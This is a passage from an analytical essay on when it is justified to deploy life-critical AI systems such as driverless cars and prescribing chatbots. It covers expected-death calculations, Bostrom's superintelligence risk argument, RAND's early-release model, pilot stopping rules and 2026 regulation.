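Even people who agree on p may disagree about what to do. The break-even calculation treats a 1% yearly chance of 10,000 deaths as equal to 100 deaths every year, but many regulators treat the rare large accident as worse. Dutch guidance on dangerous industrial sites suggests that accidents that kill ten times as many people should be a hundred times rarer. Extended to 10,000 deaths, the limit would be a chance of about 1 in 100 billion a year.

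One reason for that strictness is that a disaster on this scale can overwhelm hospitals and leave whole towns without the people who would have rebuilt them, so its harm goes beyond the number of deaths. Another is that the estimate of p is more likely to be badly wrong than the estimate of the 100 lives, as the FAA's figure suggests.

While a strict standard keeps the system switched off, people die whom it could have saved. If p is really 0.1%, the system saves 90 lives a year on balance. Over 50 years that is an expected 4,500 lives, with about a 5% chance that the failure happens at least once. A regulator who refuses to allow the system avoids a disaster that would make the news, but accepts a larger expected number of deaths that would not be reported.

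Multiplying small chances by huge losses also lets a critic block any technology by imagining a large enough disaster. A one-in-a-billion yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people counts as 8 deaths a year, and nobody can show that a new technology's risk is lower than that. Ignoring every chance below some cut-off doesn't work either, because the result depends on the time period used. A 1% chance per year is about 1 in 36,500 per day, which could fall below the cut-off. A more defensible rule is to give a small probability weight only when there is some evidence of a mechanism, such as a shared update channel or a known security flaw.

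In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a case for accepting risk. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares building *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that with it medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it had a chance x of killing everyone, it would raise average life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%.

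The 97% limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. If it added none, no risk of death would be worth taking for the sake of longer life.

Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year. A year's delay then cuts the risk by 2 percentage points. But if people have 40 years left to live, about 2.5% of them die each year, and four in five of those would have lived to see a successful launch, which is also 2% of people. Under these assumptions, waiting is worth it only when the risk is above 20%. From a 50% risk, the best delay would be about nine years. He favours moving quickly to the point where the technology is ready, then pausing briefly before full release.

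The calculation counts only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and anyone who gives weight to those lives would accept only a far smaller risk, and a longer delay. Bostrom deliberately left that view out. In a note with the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says other factors would matter for an overall judgement. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calls the paper's case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and points out that his own survival is also at stake.

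The surgery comparison is also imperfect because a patient can refuse an operation, while a launch would impose the risk on everyone, including those who would rather live out their 40 years. Surgeons know their death rates from operating on many people, one at a time, and have learned from those who died. Nobody has a record like that for superintelligence, and if the first attempt killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it.

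## When it is justified to deploy a system in order to learn

Some evidence about how a system affects deaths can only come from using it. *Deploy-to-learn* means releasing a system before anyone knows its net effect, partly to measure that effect. A failed launch of superintelligence might leave no survivors to learn from it. People can stop a failing pilot of driverless taxis or prescribing software, but the harm it does before then still needs a justification.

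### RAND's case for early release

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, argues that waiting for very safe driverless cars would lead to more deaths. It compares allowing the cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), the comparison covered 500 scenarios, and early release saved more lives over the long term in all of them.

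| | Release in 2020 | Release in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at release | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars cover 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the 2020 scenario the cars keep improving after release, and by 2035 they are about 90% safer than human drivers.

Most of the gap comes from when people start buying the cars, as a rough version of the model shows. Suppose human drivers would kill 40,000 people every year, the early cars' share of all miles driven rises by two percentage points a year, and over the first 15 years the cars go steadily from 10% safer than human drivers to 90% safer. They would save about 57,000 lives in those 15 years and 840,000 by 2070. (RAND's total is higher because it assumes that travel grows.) If the first cars were 10% more dangerous than human drivers but still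 became 90% safer by 2035, the total would fall by only about 6,000.

The same reasoning would support selling cars known to be worse than human drivers, though Kalra and Groves don't propose this. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object that such arguments gloss over the added risk to people on the road now, while everyone hopes the technology will mature.

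The result also depends on the assumed pace of uptake and improvement, which the user supplies and the model does not predict (Kalra and Groves, 2017, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*). Each of the 500 scenarios is one set of assumptions. Under the early policy, the cars always start out safer than human drivers, so deploying early can save fewer lives than waiting only if waiting makes the cars improve or sell much faster.

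The policy also assumes that people can tell when a car is 10% safer. Showing this from death counts would take more than 50 billion miles of driving, and RAND acknowledges that no accepted method exists. RAND also discloses that Kalra's spouse had worked on Google's driverless cars and co-founded the robotics company Nuro, and says this did not influence the report.

### Learning without mass release

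Waiting would be no worse than early release if cars could improve quickly without wide deployment. Kalra and Groves thought this implausible, but Waymo's record suggests they were too pessimistic. The IIHS researchers found 81% fewer injury crashes over 50 million driverless miles, about 1/64,000 of the miles Americans drive in a year. Waymo reached that level with a small fleet, on streets it had chosen, after years of testing with safety drivers.

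Some public driving seems necessary. Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's self-driving car project, told a federal panel that prototypes need road tests to validate them, according to Reason Foundation's *The Critical Role of On-Road Testing for Automated Vehicle Development*. But he also said that developers record traffic with sensors on human-driven cars and rerun the data repeatedly. Neither testing prototypes nor recording traffic requires selling the cars to the public.

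This weakens the argument that mass release is needed for learning, but not the argument about lost time. In the rough model, a car that is 90% safer and goes on sale in 2035 saves about 576,000 lives by 2070 if it takes 30 years to reach 80% of miles. That is still far fewer than 840,000.

An early disaster could delay the benefits as much as caution does. If a crash in 2025 halted sales for ten years, and uptake then restarted from zero at the old pace, early release would save about 444,000 lives, hardly more than the 432,000 from waiting until 2040. A halt of 15 years would make early release clearly worse than waiting. Kalra warned that a backlash could cause the greatest loss of life, and thought the right threshold lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

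A ten-year halt looks pessimistic given events since. Cruise's driverless service ended because one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but Waymo kept growing, and the Chinese suspension after the Wuhan failure lasted only months. But neither accident killed anyone. Koopman and Widen also cite research suggesting that people might tolerate a car four or five times as safe as a human driver, but would broadly accept only one about a hundred times as safe. The public would have little tolerance for a bad crash by a car that is only 10% safer.

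### What a pilot is worth

A regulator can also allow a limited release and use the result to decide on a wider one. Suppose human driving causes 10 deaths per billion miles, and a new system would cause either 5, with probability 0.6, or 15, with probability 0.4. The decision covers 10 billion miles.

Releasing the system everywhere saves 50 lives if it is safe and leads to 50 more deaths if it is dangerous. On average, that saves 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10 lives. If the system instead drives 1 billion miles first, and the regulator stops it if there are 10 or more deaths, the Poisson distribution gives the chance that it passes.

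| | If the system is safe | If it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved during the pilot | 5 | −5 |
| Chance of 9 deaths or fewer | 96.8% | 7.0% |
| Lives saved over the other 9 billion miles, if released | 45 | −45 |
| Average lives saved in total | 5 + 0.968 × 45 = 48.6 | −5 − 0.070 × 45 = −8.1 |

The average of the two totals, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.6 × 48.6 − 0.4 × 8.1, or about 26 lives saved. If the regulator knew in advance which system it had, the average would be 30, so the pilot provides most of the benefit of perfect knowledge.

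The best point to stop the pilot is after 10 deaths, because the probability that the system is safe falls from 63% after 9 deaths to 36% after 10. The length of the pilot also matters.

| Pilot | Stop at | Average lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 |
| 100 million miles | 2 deaths | 16 |
| 500 million miles | 5 deaths | 23 |
| 1 billion miles | 10 deaths | 26 |
| 2 billion miles | 19 deaths | 26 |

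Beyond about a billion miles, the extra information no longer repays the delay.

A rare catastrophe can cancel a system's whole benefit without occurring in the pilot. If the system also had a fault with a 1 in 2,500 chance, per billion miles, of killing 10,000 people, it would cause an average of 4 extra deaths per billion miles. With the same stopping rule, the system would drive an average of about 6.5 billion miles, so the fault would kill an average of 26 people and reduce the pilot's expected saving to roughly zero. More than 99% of pilots would still finish without revealing the fault, so the regulator would also need stress tests or a limit on the size of the fleet.

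Slow learning also reduces the benefit. Suppose the 10 billion miles are driven at a rate of a billion a year. A pilot fleet that covers 500 million miles a year needs two years, during which people drive another billion miles, and the average saving falls from 26 lives to 23. At 100 million miles a year, the pilot would take all ten years and save an average of one life. With a fleet that small, a regulator would do better to decide after one year and stop if there have been two or more deaths, which saves about 15 lives on average.

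The opposite mistake is to let the fleet grow while investigators are still counting deaths. If the fleet drove another 2 billion miles before anyone acted on the pilot, the average saving would be 22 lives. Counting serious injuries as well as deaths would speed up the decision, provided that deaths fall in proportion to injuries.

### Stopping rules and who applies them

The pilot's rule works only if the regulator sets it beforehand. A company that has just recorded its tenth death can find a reason to exclude one, perhaps because another driver was at fault or because an update has since fixed the problem. Each reason may be true, but a company that looks for such reasons only after bad results will release too many dangerous systems.

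Running the pilot for the full billion miles is wasteful if the answer is clear sooner. Checking the results of an ordinary test repeatedly raises the chance of error, so statisticians use *sequential tests*, which are designed for repeated checks. Abraham Wald's 1945 test compares how probable the record is under each possibility. In the pilot, every death multiplies the odds that the system is dangerous by 3, because the dangerous system causes three times as many deaths per mile as the safe one. Every 100 million miles of driving divides those odds by about 2.7. The regulator acts when the record is 19 times as probable under one possibility as under the other, which keeps the chance of each kind of error to about 5%.

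Under this rule, the regulator stops the system if it has three deaths in its first 35 million miles, and releases it if it reaches 294 million miles with none. One death postpones release to 404 million miles. The test takes about 600 million miles on average if the system is safe and about 500 million if it is dangerous. It saves about 27 lives, slightly more than the fixed pilot. A real regulator would have to consider more than two possible death rates, and would need wider limits.

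Medical trials often plan a few looks at the data and require much stronger evidence at the early ones. In one common design with five looks, the trial stops at the first only if chance would produce such a large difference no more than about five times in a million. At the last look, the limit is about 4 in 100.

In a clinical trial, an independent monitoring board usually sees the deaths in each group while the sponsor and the doctors do not, and it can recommend stopping for harm or for clear benefit. A robotaxi company knows about its own crashes, but it could let such a board decide whether to stop. Cruise's false report to federal investigators is a good argument for doing so. The board would also need the right to publish, which METR did not have when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

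The board can't do its job without figures on how much a system is used and how much harm it does. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) proposes requiring companies that test driverless cars to share detailed data on their operations, with more detail for crashes, near-crashes and disengagements. The federal crash reports, which lack mileage, fall well short of this.

Releasing a system in stages can also supply a comparison group if the order is random. Waymo served the public in 10 American cities in early 2026 (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*) and in 15 by November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). If the order of the next cities were drawn by lot, researchers could compare all road injuries in the early and late cities, including those from crashes in which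 no Waymo made contact. But if the cars cover 1% of a city's miles and prevent 80% of the injuries on them, the city's total falls by 0.8%, too little to distinguish from normal yearly variation. For now, randomised release is more useful for hospital software and prescribing.

### The rules in 2026

American federal law does not require approval before a new car is sold. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the safety standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if a feature poses an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen point out that the agency applies this test to one dangerous behaviour at a time. Banning a vehicle because its overall crash rate was too high would be a large departure from past practice. So NHTSA would probably act on cars that drive past stopped school buses well before it acted on a high death rate.

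California requires permits for driverless cars, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can change them. In November 2026 it changed Waymo's to ban freeway driving, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that the incidents happened despite earlier restrictions and fixes, and that Waymo had already paused freeway driving in several cities in May to work on how its cars handle construction zones.

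Nobody was hurt in these incidents, so a rule based on deaths would not have stopped the cars. The DMV acted because the failure continued after Waymo tried to fix it, which seems right when road workers are standing in the closed lanes. To return, Waymo must provide "sufficient evidence" that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. That gives the DMV a lot of discretion, and a published test would be fairer to both sides. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the rest of the freeway, the ban also leads to deaths, but there is too little freeway mileage to tell.

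Other Californian rules deal with harm that crash counts miss. *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (Asperin, 2026) describes a law that lets police cite the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. From 2028, a driverless car that blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes can bring a fine of up to $10,000, according to *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (International Business Times UK, 2026). The fines should at least produce a record of the longest delays to emergency crews.

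In August, California also approved the first tests of driverless heavy trucks, by Aurora, Kodiak and others (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). The Teamsters union is suing over the new rules. A good record with taxis on city streets is weak evidence of how safely a loaded truck will drive, so these tests need their own baseline from the start.

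Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to adopt safety principles that make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that make the roads safer overall. This standard is stricter than beating the average driver and, like the sober-driver baseline, harder to check with statistics. It will probably be applied by judging how the vehicle behaves, as Koopman wanted for the Santa Monica crash. Ministers planned small commercial pilots from spring 2026, and the full system was not due until the second half of 2027.

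Medical devices in the United States do need permission before sale, but many AI products get it by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, which seldom requires a trial that counts deaths. Once a device is on sale, the manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have contributed to. Like the crash reports, these reports lack a measure of use, here the number of patients treated. Since late 2024, guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let manufacturers get advance permission for specified kinds of update. This partly solves the problem of new versions, as long as the agreed tests would catch a harmful update.

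In 2026 Utah became the first American state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor (Constantin, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, 2026). State and federal laws do not allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to step in (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). By July the state's medical board wanted Doctronic, the company running the pilot, to stop it.

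Utah expanded the programme instead. In October it let Nolla Health's software write first-time prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). People outside the companies will assess the new pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

Staged review and outside evaluators are sensible, but review by doctors can miss rare errors. If physicians checked 250 renewals and found no dangerous mistake, they could rule out only error rates above about 1.2%. They would also learn nothing about patients who would have run out of medicine without the chatbot, who would account for most of the lives saved. Randomly offering patients the chatbot or the usual route, then counting hospital admissions and lapsed prescriptions in both groups, would measure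 the harm from errors together with the benefit of fewer lapses.

### Who bears the risk of learning

The invented fleet from the opening section saves nine people, but two others die who would otherwise have lived. Someone who counts total lives will say that refusing the fleet means choosing the nine deaths. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) calls a version of this argument perhaps the strongest one against spending time on the ethics of driverless cars, since anything that slows automation harms the people who die in the meantime.

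A gain for one group may come at the expense of another, as in the earlier example where road deaths halved but pedestrian deaths doubled. Koopman and Widen also argue that a good average safety record does not excuse any particular act. If a car runs a red light and kills someone, its maker should answer for that death as a human driver would, even if the fleet has halved deaths overall.

Much of this disagreement goes away if we compare each person's risk with and without the cars, before anyone knows who will crash. A pedestrian whose own chance of dying falls has a good reason to accept the cars, even though she may turn out to be one of the two, but she has no such reason if her chance rises so that passengers can be safer. A 2020 European Commission report similarly recommends that no category of road user should face more risk, even if total harm falls. Designers can't leave the distribution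 of risk to chance because, as Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, software distributes risk even in ordinary traffic.

By this standard, the pilot above is easy to defend. Averaged over the two possibilities, the system's death rate is 9 per billion miles, compared with 10 for human drivers, so on the evidence available at the start, nobody near it faces extra risk.

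If the system is instead safe with probability 0.4, the average becomes 11. On average, full release would now add 10 deaths, while the pilot would still save about 14.5 lives, but only because people in the pilot face extra danger for the sake of those who travel later. Koopman and Widen call such a transfer from present to future road users ethically controversial, and add that future benefits need discounting because they may never arrive. Someone who counts only total lives would run this pilot, but someone who thinks nobody should bear extra risk for others without agreeing to it would not.

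Passengers can consent to a test by getting into the vehicle, but bystanders don't have that choice. Asking each pedestrian for permission is impractical, because a single refusal would rule out testing on that street. In *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) borrow the principle of informed consent from medical ethics and argue that testers should at least tell unsuspecting people that they are the subjects of an experiment.

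People already put one another at risk by driving, and nobody asks pedestrians to consent to learner drivers. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) notes that philosophers have widely assumed this is permissible without examining it much. If it is, only a system that adds risk needs special consent or some substitute for it. American rules for emergency medicine offer a model, since they sometimes let researchers enrol unconscious patients without consent, provided the researchers first consult the community and publish their plans.

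### Conditions for release

Together, these arguments support releasing a system in order to learn when it meets the following conditions.

1. Simulation, replayed recordings, closed tracks and supervised use can't answer the remaining question. Waymo's early record suggests that they can answer more than RAND assumed.
2. On the evidence available at the start, people in the pilot and near it face no more risk than they would without the system. If they do face more, only volunteers should bear it, because bystanders have not agreed to it.
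3. No identifiable group, such as pedestrians or road workers, ends up in more danger so that others can be safer.
4. The release is small enough that people could bear its worst shared failure, and the operator has staged the likeliest failures on purpose. A clean pilot says almost nothing about a 1 in 2,500 catastrophe.
5. The pilot is big and quick enough to affect the decision. In the worked example, 100 million miles saves 16 lives on average and a billion saves 26, but a billion miles spread over ten years saves one.
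6. The regulator fixes the baseline, the outcomes and the stopping rule before the first result, and a body independent of the operator applies them. Otherwise the operator can explain away the tenth death.
7. Regulators can also stop the system for a dangerous pattern before anyone dies, as California did with the construction zones.
8. The operator must report use as well as harm, including harm that its system caused without touching anyone. Without the miles or the patients, no one can calculate a rate.
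9. Local people know that the pilot is happening, can get compensation from the operator, and can vote out the officials who allowed it.
10. If the system passes, wider release follows promptly. Each further billion miles that people drive while a safe system waits costs five lives in the example, which is the part of RAND's argument that holds up best.
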